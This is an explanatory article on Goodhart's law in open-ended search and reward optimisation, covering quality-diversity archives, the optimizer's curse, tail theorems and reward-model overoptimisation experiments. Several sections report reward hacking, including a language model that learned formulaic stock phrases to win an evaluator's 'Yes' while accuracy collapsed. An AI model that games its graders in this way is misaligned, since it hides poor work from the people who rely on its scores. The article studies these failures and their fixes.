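# Goodhart failures of the criteria used to judge open-ended exploration

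## What does it mean for a criterion to fail in open-ended exploration?

Open-ended exploration is a search meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no final target. People have used it to collect robot gaits, robot designs and mathematical results. Such a search generates far more than anyone wants, so the designer needs a criterion for choosing what to keep, and that criterion is almost always a proxy for what the designer values. A strong search tends to find things that score well on the proxy but lack that value. Writers on the subject usually call this an example of Goodhart's law, which began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy and is now applied in most fields that measure performance.

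A small, clear example comes from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, in which Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) wanted a collection of ways for a humanoid robot to move forward in a physics simulator. They sorted gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for each combination of the two shares. One entry is a jump in which the feet touch the ground 30% and 22% of the time.

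Walking simulations usually end a run once the robot's torso drops below a certain height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, explains that a fallen robot wastes computing time and that its thrashing on the floor lowers the score of the good steps before the fall. In one anecdote, Batra's team describes removing this rule to see what the search would find. They had assumed that the search could not reach the corner of the map where neither foot ever touches the ground, since such a gait made no sense to them. Without the rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, "kind of like it's gliding on the ground", with foot contact near zero on both sides.

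### Goal, criterion, evaluator, exploit

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants from the search, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the humanoid, it was something like a broad range of ways to walk, run and hop. The *criterion*, also called a proxy, is the measure that decides which outcomes the search keeps. In the humanoid search, foot contact determined a candidate's type of gait, and forward speed determined whether it beat other candidates of that type. The *evaluator* is whatever applies the criterion. Here it was simulator code that counts contacts and measures speed, but it can also be a test suite, a learned model or a person. An *exploit* is an outcome that scores high only because the criterion differs from the intended goal. For example, the hip glide qualifies as a gait without foot contact because the simulator doesn't count hip contacts.

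The height rule was meant to save computation and stabilize learning, but it also enforced a part of the intended goal, "stay upright", that the foot-contact numbers did not measure. When the team removed the rule, they removed that requirement too. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a weakness of the learning environment rather than a flaw in the score, though they grant that the boundary is fuzzy. Here it makes sense to count the rule as part of the criterion, because a rule that ends a run affects what survives, as a score does.

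The story is modest evidence because it is a first-hand recollection that gives no speed for the gait and no count of how often it appeared. Dharna and colleagues compare it to a six-legged robot for which an earlier search found a way of moving quickly upside down, also with no feet on the ground. Batra's team removed the rule out of curiosity, so it is debatable whether the hip glide was a failure. It was at least an outcome that fitted the measure and that its designers had thought impossible.

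### How exploration differs from hitting a target

Ordinary optimisation has one target and returns one answer or a handful. If an answer is an exploit, somebody will probably notice, because there are so few to check. Open-ended exploration keeps an *archive* of outcomes, from which it draws starting points for new ones. In *quality-diversity search*, the family that includes the humanoid experiment, the archive holds the best outcome found so far of each kind.

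The standard example of the family is MAP-Elites, which produced the upside-down gait of the six-legged robot. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot designs. The user first picks a performance measure f(x), say the speed of the robot that a description x produces, and then a few features b(x) by which to sort the robots, say height, weight and energy use per metre. Cutting each feature's range into intervals gives a grid of cells, one for tall, heavy, efficient robots, one for tall, heavy, inefficient robots, and so on. The program generates a batch of random designs, tests them, and puts each in its cell, keeping the fastest where several land in the same one. After that it repeats a short cycle:

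1. Choose an occupied cell at random and take the design that occupies it.
2. Make a copy with random changes, or cross the design with another.
3. Test the new design, and record its performance and its features.
4. Look up the cell that matches those features. If the cell is empty, the new design moves in. If it already has an occupant, the new design moves in only when it performs better, and the program throws the old occupant away.

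The cycle repeats until the time or computing budget runs out, or until the archive reaches a chosen state, such as a given share of cells filled. Mouret and Clune call this "illumination" to distinguish it from optimisation, because it produces a map of how well one can do in every region, including regions that could never contain the best overall solution.

Batra and colleagues kept the overall scheme of MAP-Elites but changed how it generates offspring. They aim to maximise the sum of f over all the cells of the grid. MAP-Elites makes random changes, whereas their method estimates which adjustments would raise speed or the contact time of either foot. It mixes those adjustments in varying proportions to produce a batch of offspring, then ranks the offspring by how much each improves the archive. It then moves its starting point toward whatever improved the archive most. Dharna and colleagues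 describe the method as based on novelty search, which rewards a behaviour for being new and ignores how well it performs. That is a little misleading, because Batra and colleagues' criterion includes speed from the start.

The cycle explains much of how the hip glide got its place. An empty cell admits any candidate, because the first arrival has no rival. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores, for example through the number of candidates competing for one place, and it can differ enormously between cells of the same archive. The natural baseline is the *base distribution*, the outcomes that the process would produce with no selection on the criterion. Batra's method even favours empty cells, since it compares a newcomer there with a fixed minimum score, which makes the improvement look large. No upright walk or run could claim the corner of the grid where both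 feet stay off the ground, so once the grid included that corner, it would either stay empty or be filled by something like the hip glide.

In a search for a single target, an exploit spoils the answer, but in an archive it can also produce variants that fill other cells. Mouret and Clune count it as a strength of MAP-Elites that a good design for one cell may come from altering a design in a distant cell. Exploits can spread the same way. A hip-glider that drags one foot a little has a different contact share, so it lands in a different cell and competes there on speed with gaits that the designers would recognise as walking. Batra's team did not report whether this happened to the humanoid, but nothing in the cycle would prevent it.

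The remaining difference is that nobody can list the outcomes beforehand. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may stay empty either because no possible design belongs there or because the search never found one that does. They add that nobody knows in advance which description will land in which cell, and that the algorithm would be unnecessary if one could step through the cells directly. A designer therefore can't remove the exploits from the archive before the run. Batra's team tried to reason in advance about one particular corner and got it wrong.

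MAP-Elites is a fairly constrained form of open-ended exploration. Its user fixes the grid at the start, so the kinds of outcome are known in advance and only the particular outcomes are left to find. The method is now used well beyond robotics. Mouret's page on *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists its use in AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for new mathematical facts, and in the search for prompts that make Meta's language model Llama 3 produce output it shouldn't.

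### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's sentence

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about central banks. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the original paper, begins with the new approach to monetary management that the United Kingdom adopted in 1971 and calls the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a blog's repost of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, gives more background. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had previously shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some of the breakdowns, but the worst seemed to occur in exactly the measures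 the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on the British experience as the first to mention Goodhart's law. According to the encyclopedia entry, he intended it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

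The best-known version of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropological comment on the spread of audit in British universities. Her sentence is often quoted under Goodhart's name, as it is in Dharna and colleagues.

Goodhart's statement is about an observed relationship between two quantities that breaks down once it is used for control, whereas Strathern's is about the measure itself and requires no prior statistics. Both come from settings where people can respond to being measured. The encyclopedia entry relies on this in its explanation that those under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities have their own reasons to report success. A simulated robot has no stake in its foot-contact statistics, so if the law covers the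 hip glide, it must cover something more mechanical than gaming by interested parties.

### Four variants, and an objection

Garrabrant (2017) proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The basketball examples are Garrabrant's.

- *Regressional Goodhart*: choosing high scores on an imperfect proxy also chooses errors that happen to be favourable, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
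- *Extremal Goodhart*: at extreme scores the usual link between proxy and goal may no longer hold, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal Goodhart*: where the proxy goes along with the goal without causing it, pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal, just as taking up basketball makes nobody taller.
- *Adversarial Goodhart*: an agent with other aims exploits the fact that somebody is using the proxy, for instance by lying about his height to get into a professional league.

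Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, every state of the world has a true value G and a measured value M, and a filter admits only states whose M exceeds a threshold c. Raising c means selecting harder. This filter is applied only once and is simpler than an archive. Their description of evolutionary selection, in which the states likely to appear depend on those that survived the previous round, fits quality-diversity search rather well, but it appears only in a footnote.

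A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects to two categories on the list, arguing that the adversarial one is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one isn't Goodhart's law at all. Suppose that taller players are better on average, even among the tallest. Choosing by height will still usually miss the best player, but height is no worse a guide after selection than it was before. This case doesn't fit Goodhart's wording, which requires a collapse, or Strathern's, which requires the measure to stop being good. Any definition that included it would be "really broad". The post argues for keeping the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

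Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already conceded or addressed much of this in their joint paper, and had been open about the adversarial category needing more work. They also acknowledge in the paper that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, since nobody had laid out the older terms formally. The two sides are closer on the regressional variant than they seem. Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign of the four, and says that someone who faces only this problem should still take the option with the highest score.

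Regression to the mean may also have played a part in Goodhart's original example. Central banks chose the monetary measures with the steadiest records so far, and the best of several noisy records is likely to look worse later, whether or not it is used to set policy. How much this contributed is unknown.

The objection seems right about the word, and it points to a difference between random error and cases like the hip glide. If a criterion's only flaw is random error, its top scores overstate quality, but a higher score still makes a better result more likely. The hip glide fits most naturally under the extremal heading. More selection for speed in that part of the archive would produce a faster hip-glider but never a walk.

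## Why do top scores mislead, and when does more search make things worse?

Random error alone makes top scores misleading. Suppose a candidate's true worth is G and its score is M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of G. If G and ξ both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) across candidates, they contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a candidate with score m is worth m/2 on average.

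Suppose a search draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, because each combines a candidate's true value with an error, so the top score averages about 4.6. The winner's true value averages half of that, about 2.3. The most valuable candidate in the batch is worth about 3.24 on average, but the search usually picks another with a more favorable error. With a million candidates, the top score would average about 6.9 and the winner's value about 3.4. More search still finds better candidates, but the overstatement also grows, from 2.3 to 3.4.

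This is pure regressional Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a more general version, in which the share of a high score that reflects true worth G rather than error ξ is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). The derivation assumes that G is normal and that the error is independent of G and either normal or confined to a very narrow range (in which case the formula is approximate). Under those conditions, expected worth always rises with the score, so if worth falls while scores rise, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

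### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. One of their examples, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's other simulated figures.

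The mistake is harmless with three equal options, but it becomes harmful when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style page on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of $2, and five actions worth minus $20 each, with errors that have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the action with the highest estimate leads to one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because the highest of the five noisier estimates usually exceeds the highest of the other five.

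Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker starts with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth and pulls each estimate toward it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. If the options' true values have variance τ² and an estimate's error has variance σ², the estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from the prior mean. In Arbital's example, the ten actions have an average worth of minus $5 and a standard deviation of $15. With these as the prior, the precise estimates keep 98% of their distance from the mean and the noisy ones keep about 2%. The highest estimate among the five bad actions, typically $96, drops to about minus $3, while the estimate for a good action stays near $12, so the good actions correctly rank above the bad ones.

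If all estimates are equally noisy, as in the example with 1,000 candidates, the correction halves every score and leaves the order unchanged, so it prevents the disappointment but doesn't improve the choice.

The correction also depends on having the right prior and error variances. Arbital objects that a search over a very wide space would find the places where they are wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's Curse, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, gave to the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimating a quantity, and Goodhart's Curse adds errors in defining it. If a designer's criterion U exceeds the true values V in some places, a search for high U will tend to end up in those places, even though nothing in the process aims at low V.

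More information can remove errors in estimating the designer's written criterion, but it doesn't change the gap between that criterion and the intended goal. Yudkowsky conceded on his page that nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies.

### Lucky entries in an archive

The rules of a quality-diversity archive can make the optimizer's curse permanent. MAP-Elites compares each new solution's score with the score the cell's current solution got when it was added. If the evaluation is noisy, for example because each simulation starts from a random position, the archive keeps the highest score ever seen in each cell, even when that score was partly luck.

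Suppose that every design landing in a cell has a true score of 0, measured with standard normal error. After 1,000 arrivals, the stored score will be about 3.2. A new design with a true score of 1 then needs an error above 2.2 to replace the stored one, which happens about once in 80 tries. The archive will probably reject a real improvement in favour of a lucky measurement, and the stored score never falls. This inflation is greatest in the cells with the most arrivals, so a map of the scores will also exaggerate progress in the regions the search has visited most. If the features are noisy too, a mismeasured design can land in an empty cell where it doesn't belong and stay there until a higher-scoring design arrives.

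The obvious fix is to score the occupants again. The new error is independent of the one that helped an occupant get in, so the second score equals the true worth on average. For the best of 1,000 in the first example, it would average 2.3 instead of 4.6. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the general recommendation to optimise with one proxy and then estimate the winner's worth with a second whose error is independent, as people do when they set aside test data. The second score has to replace the first or be averaged with it, because keeping the higher of the two would give the occupant another chance to be lucky.

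Averaging repeated evaluations can improve the choice of candidate as well as the estimate of its value. Four evaluations per candidate cut the error variance to a quarter, which raises the true value of the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 from about 2.3 to about 2.9. Using the same 4,000 evaluations on 4,000 candidates, one each, raises it only to about 2.6. At this noise level, it is better to use some of the budget to re-evaluate candidates than to use all of it to search for more.

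Re-evaluation doesn't catch exploits, however. The humanoid that slid along on its hips in Batra's search would presumably have much the same speed and foot contact on every rerun. If a score drops on re-evaluation, it was partly luck, but a score that stays high could come from either a good result or an exploit.

### One exploit in ten thousand

More search can make the expected result worse only if the evaluator's errors are different among the top scorers than elsewhere. In a simple example, each ordinary candidate's score equals its worth, which follows a standard normal distribution, but one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 10 and is worth 0.

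An ordinary candidate almost never reaches 10, so an exploit wins whenever the batch contains one. A batch of n candidates contains no exploit with probability 0.9999ⁿ, and the winner is then worth the largest of n normal draws. The winner's average worth is therefore 0.9999ⁿ times the expected value of that largest draw.

| Candidates | Average top score | Chance that an exploit wins | Average worth of the winner |
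|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The winner's worth peaks at just under 1,000 candidates, while the top score keeps rising throughout. Someone who watched only the scores would think the search made its best progress between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, but the winner's worth halved over that range.

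The usual checks would not have caught this failure. Over the whole population, the correlation between score and worth is 0.995. It is only 0.71 for the noisy criterion at the start of this section, yet that criterion keeps helping however long the search runs. Inspecting 1,000 random candidates by hand would not help much either, because nine times out of ten the sample would contain no exploit.

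In an archive, the damage can be hard to see until someone picks out the highest-scoring entries. If an archive has 1,000 cells and each receives 1,000 candidates, about 95 cells end up with an exploit, but the average worth per cell is 2.9, close to the best achievable. When the archive is sorted by score, the exploits take the first 95 places. Sorting is a further round of selection, so a million candidates compete for the top place. This calculation treats candidates as independent draws. A search that breeds new candidates from its archive would probably do worse, since variants of an exploit are often exploits too.

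The example is a case of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways it arises. Sometimes the criterion is a simplification that works well enough over the ordinary range, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that curves further out. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge, which may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The rare exploits belong to the second kind.

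*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which more search makes things worse without any separate class of exploits. Suppose the goal and proxy are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. At first, choosing the highest proxy value from a larger sample also gives a better goal value. With enough samples, the boundary determines which point is chosen, even though the correlation is real. The search reaches the point on the circle with the highest proxy value, where the goal value is only average.

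### Heavy tails and light tails

A more general approach is to allow any distribution of errors, keep only candidates that score above a threshold, and see how their worth changes as the threshold rises without limit. The result depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast large errors become rare. The tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as people often find with financial returns. The normal distribution has a light tail.

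*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two contrasting results for a score equal to worth plus an independent error.

- Suppose that worth has a finite average, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and that the tail of worth is lighter than the tail of the error by a factor of more than t, where t is the threshold. Then the expected worth of the selected candidates goes back to the average of the unselected ones as t rises. The search achieves unlimited scores and no benefit, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.
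- Suppose instead that the error's tail is very light, so that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t. If worth has a finite average and no upper limit, the expected worth of the selected candidates grows without bound.

If large errors are extremely rare, a huge score requires a good deal of worth. If errors have a heavy tail, one enormous error is a much more likely explanation for the score, and that error carries no information about worth.

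Whether the error is independent of worth matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of worth. Worth is standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get an error with variance 4, and the evaluator scores everyone else exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors, because errors that large are more common than worth that high. The footnote gives the limiting worth as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Even with this correction, an unlimited search gets no further than one standard deviation above the average.

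Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, sort outcomes into four cases. There is no Goodhart effect if score and goal stay positively correlated among the selected candidates and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign case, that correlation falls to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

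They find the benign case when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the expected goal given a score above a high threshold m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With independent errors and equal variances, the factor is again one half. The condition on the variances is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for a + c to be positive, which means that score and goal correlate positively before selection.

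Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that for light tails, dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect. This seems too broad, because their proof covers only jointly normal distributions, and the footnote example from Kwa and colleagues has light tails and a dependent error but its outcome belongs in the weak case.

Their strong case is a single constructed example. The goal follows an exponential distribution, so it can't go below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal falls toward zero in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger shape parameter b means a lighter tail. So a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster here, the opposite of what earlier work found for independent errors.

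These results all describe what happens in the limit, which can take a very large number of candidates to approach. In the rare-exploit example, no exploit scores above 10. Once the threshold passes 10, only correctly scored candidates remain, so there is no Goodhart effect by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions. But a search would need roughly 10²³ candidates to reach that threshold, and between 100,000 candidates and that number it would return almost nothing of value.

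### Measuring how hard a search selects

To compare such calculations with real systems, researchers need a measure of selection pressure that doesn't depend on the score's units. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. To compute it, they divide each outcome's probability after selection by its probability before, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the result over the outcomes that the search selects. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

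The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which one draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues give its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Let u be a candidate's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Before selection, all values of u are equally likely.
2. After selection, the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank lower.
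3. The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n the average of log u is −1/n.

Selection pressure is 3.6 nats with 100 candidates, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10 with 60,000. Measured this way, it grows very slowly with the number of candidates, and brute-force sampling soon takes a lot of compute.

In a post from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI explains how its researchers used best-of-n to watch for Goodhart effects. They estimated the true value for every n up to N from a single batch of N samples, by ranking the batch by proxy score and weighting each sample's true score by the share of size-n subsets in which it would come first. On tasks such as summarisation, they could typically push reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would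 take about 60,000 samples per answer, though OpenAI warns that nats are not equivalent across methods.

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model during training, to try to keep a model where its reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when rewards under the starting model have a heavy tail. For any target average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy (a rule for producing outputs) then meets both. The construction raises the total probability of all outcomes with reward above a high level t to c/t, so that these outcomes add roughly c to the average reward. Because a heavy tail makes such outcomes less rare to begin with, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. With a light tail, a limit on KL also limits the average reward. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and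 Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and KL.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true quality changes as a search against a proxy gets stronger. The proxy was a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout.

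With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The square root is a natural choice, because the largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), so under pure noise both score and worth would rise in nearly a straight line with d. The β term bends the line downward. For best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at e, or about 2.7, times that distance.

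Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A parabola in d fitted those results about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

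Ordinary independent noise can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy scores length highly, and a strong search keeps lengthening answers past the point where it helps. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

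*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an answer from the far end of such a curve. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the model named no company and kept repeating that companies should "ensure transparency and ensure integrity". The answer received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

Over-optimised text can also be perfectly readable. In an earlier accident at OpenAI, researchers optimised a GPT model too hard for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding in a new section. This kind of failure is especially damaging for open-ended exploration because a criterion that rates outcomes one at a time does not reward variety. Each story might pass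 as cheerful if read alone, and the loss of variety shows only when somebody compares several.

Gao's falling curves are hard to reconcile with the theorems on tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random token sequences, and the rewards that one of them gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A directed search for high-reward text also found only modest rewards. If the tails are light and the errors are independent of the goal, there should be no decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the goal, and that whatever increases the proxy's error may also make the text worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

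The rare-exploit example suggests that dependence is enough to explain the decline, since the decline there is total even though the errors are bounded. Samples of this size would also provide little information about exploits rarer than one in 30,000, and selection in Gao's largest experiment was strong enough to reach them.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the useful amount of search to the amount of data behind the proxy. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. The log M ceiling arises because the data contain information only about the answers that appear in them, of which there are at most 2M. No method can do better on average than picking the best of those, and the best of 2M normal draws is about √(2 log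 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

For best-of-n, where K is about log n, this means the number of candidates worth searching grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this law the gain levels off but doesn't fall, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs a separate explanation, such as errors that depend on the goal.

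### A model that learned to get a "Yes"

The same rise and collapse can happen when the evaluator is a language model answering a plain question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the model graded itself. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as in a comparison run that checked answers against the correct ones.

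When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, the reward kept increasing while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever is put forward. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators would accept.

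Rentschler and Roberts got much better results when they wrote the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the training problems. With a share of 10%, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They think the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

The logarithm in the reward may also have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. When the evaluator can see the true answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of "Yes", the reward is about 7 lower than for a right one. If the evaluator can see the answer to one problem in ten, this penalty far outweighs the gain from the phrase, and at one in a hundred the two roughly balance. A reward with a floor would penalize exploits less heavily, so it might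 need a larger share of known answers. The method also needs some problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but may be scarce or absent in a search for new kinds of things.

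## Why do winning outcomes lie at the edge of what is allowed?

A criterion that leaves something out can lead a strong search astray, even when the evaluator makes no errors and everything the criterion rewards is worth having. The search tends to end at an outcome that is extreme in whatever the criterion leaves out. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* names this tendency, which is one of the routes to extremal Goodhart.

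The standard example began as a serious proposal by Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky, who quotes the passage in *Magical Categories*, objected that a powerful machine with such values would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

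The faces are tiny because smaller ones need less material. Suppose the machine has a fixed amount of material and its score is the number of smiling faces it makes. A face one-tenth as tall needs about a thousandth of the material, so the machine can make about a thousand times as many. Shrinking the faces raises the score until the recogniser stops classifying them as smiles, so the best solution lies at that limit. Maximising makes the ambiguity of what counts as a smile a bigger problem, because it systematically selects odd cases that a random choice might produce only occasionally. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

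Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) answered Yudkowsky's claim that even a recogniser trained by experts on human behaviour would accept "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky had added that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to build them. Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build far better recognition of human expressions. That is a fair answer to the mannequin example, since a good enough recogniser would reject them. But a recogniser that accepted only real, living people would still not restrict how the machine made them smile. Hibbard later wrote a note about his proposal, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012).

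### What happens to a good that the criterion omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes and the designer values all of them, but the criterion uses only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

- The designer's true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. More of anything uses up some shared resource.
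- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The criterion is continuous and rises with each of its J attributes, and the search eventually reaches the highest attainable score or, if there is no highest, raises the score without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the search could lower it a little, use the freed resource to increase a measured attribute, and get a higher score, so the search would not have settled.

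For example, suppose someone has a budget of 12 to split among four goods. The true value is the product of all four amounts, but the criterion multiplies only the first three.

| Split | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 43 | 64 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 64 | 0 |

Score and value rise together from the first row to the second, so a designer who checked the criterion over that range would find it reliable. After that, the score more than doubles while the value falls to zero. The best split also lies on an edge, because it uses the whole budget, but the harmful edge is the one where the fourth good runs out.

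To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on increasing it slightly. Here, a good's sensitivity is the product of the other three amounts. In the first row, each measured good has a sensitivity of 24 and the omitted good only 8, so shifting budget to the measured goods helps. At the equal split, all four have a sensitivity of 27. By the third row, the measured goods have fallen to 18 and the omitted good has risen to 43, and every further shift does more harm than the last.

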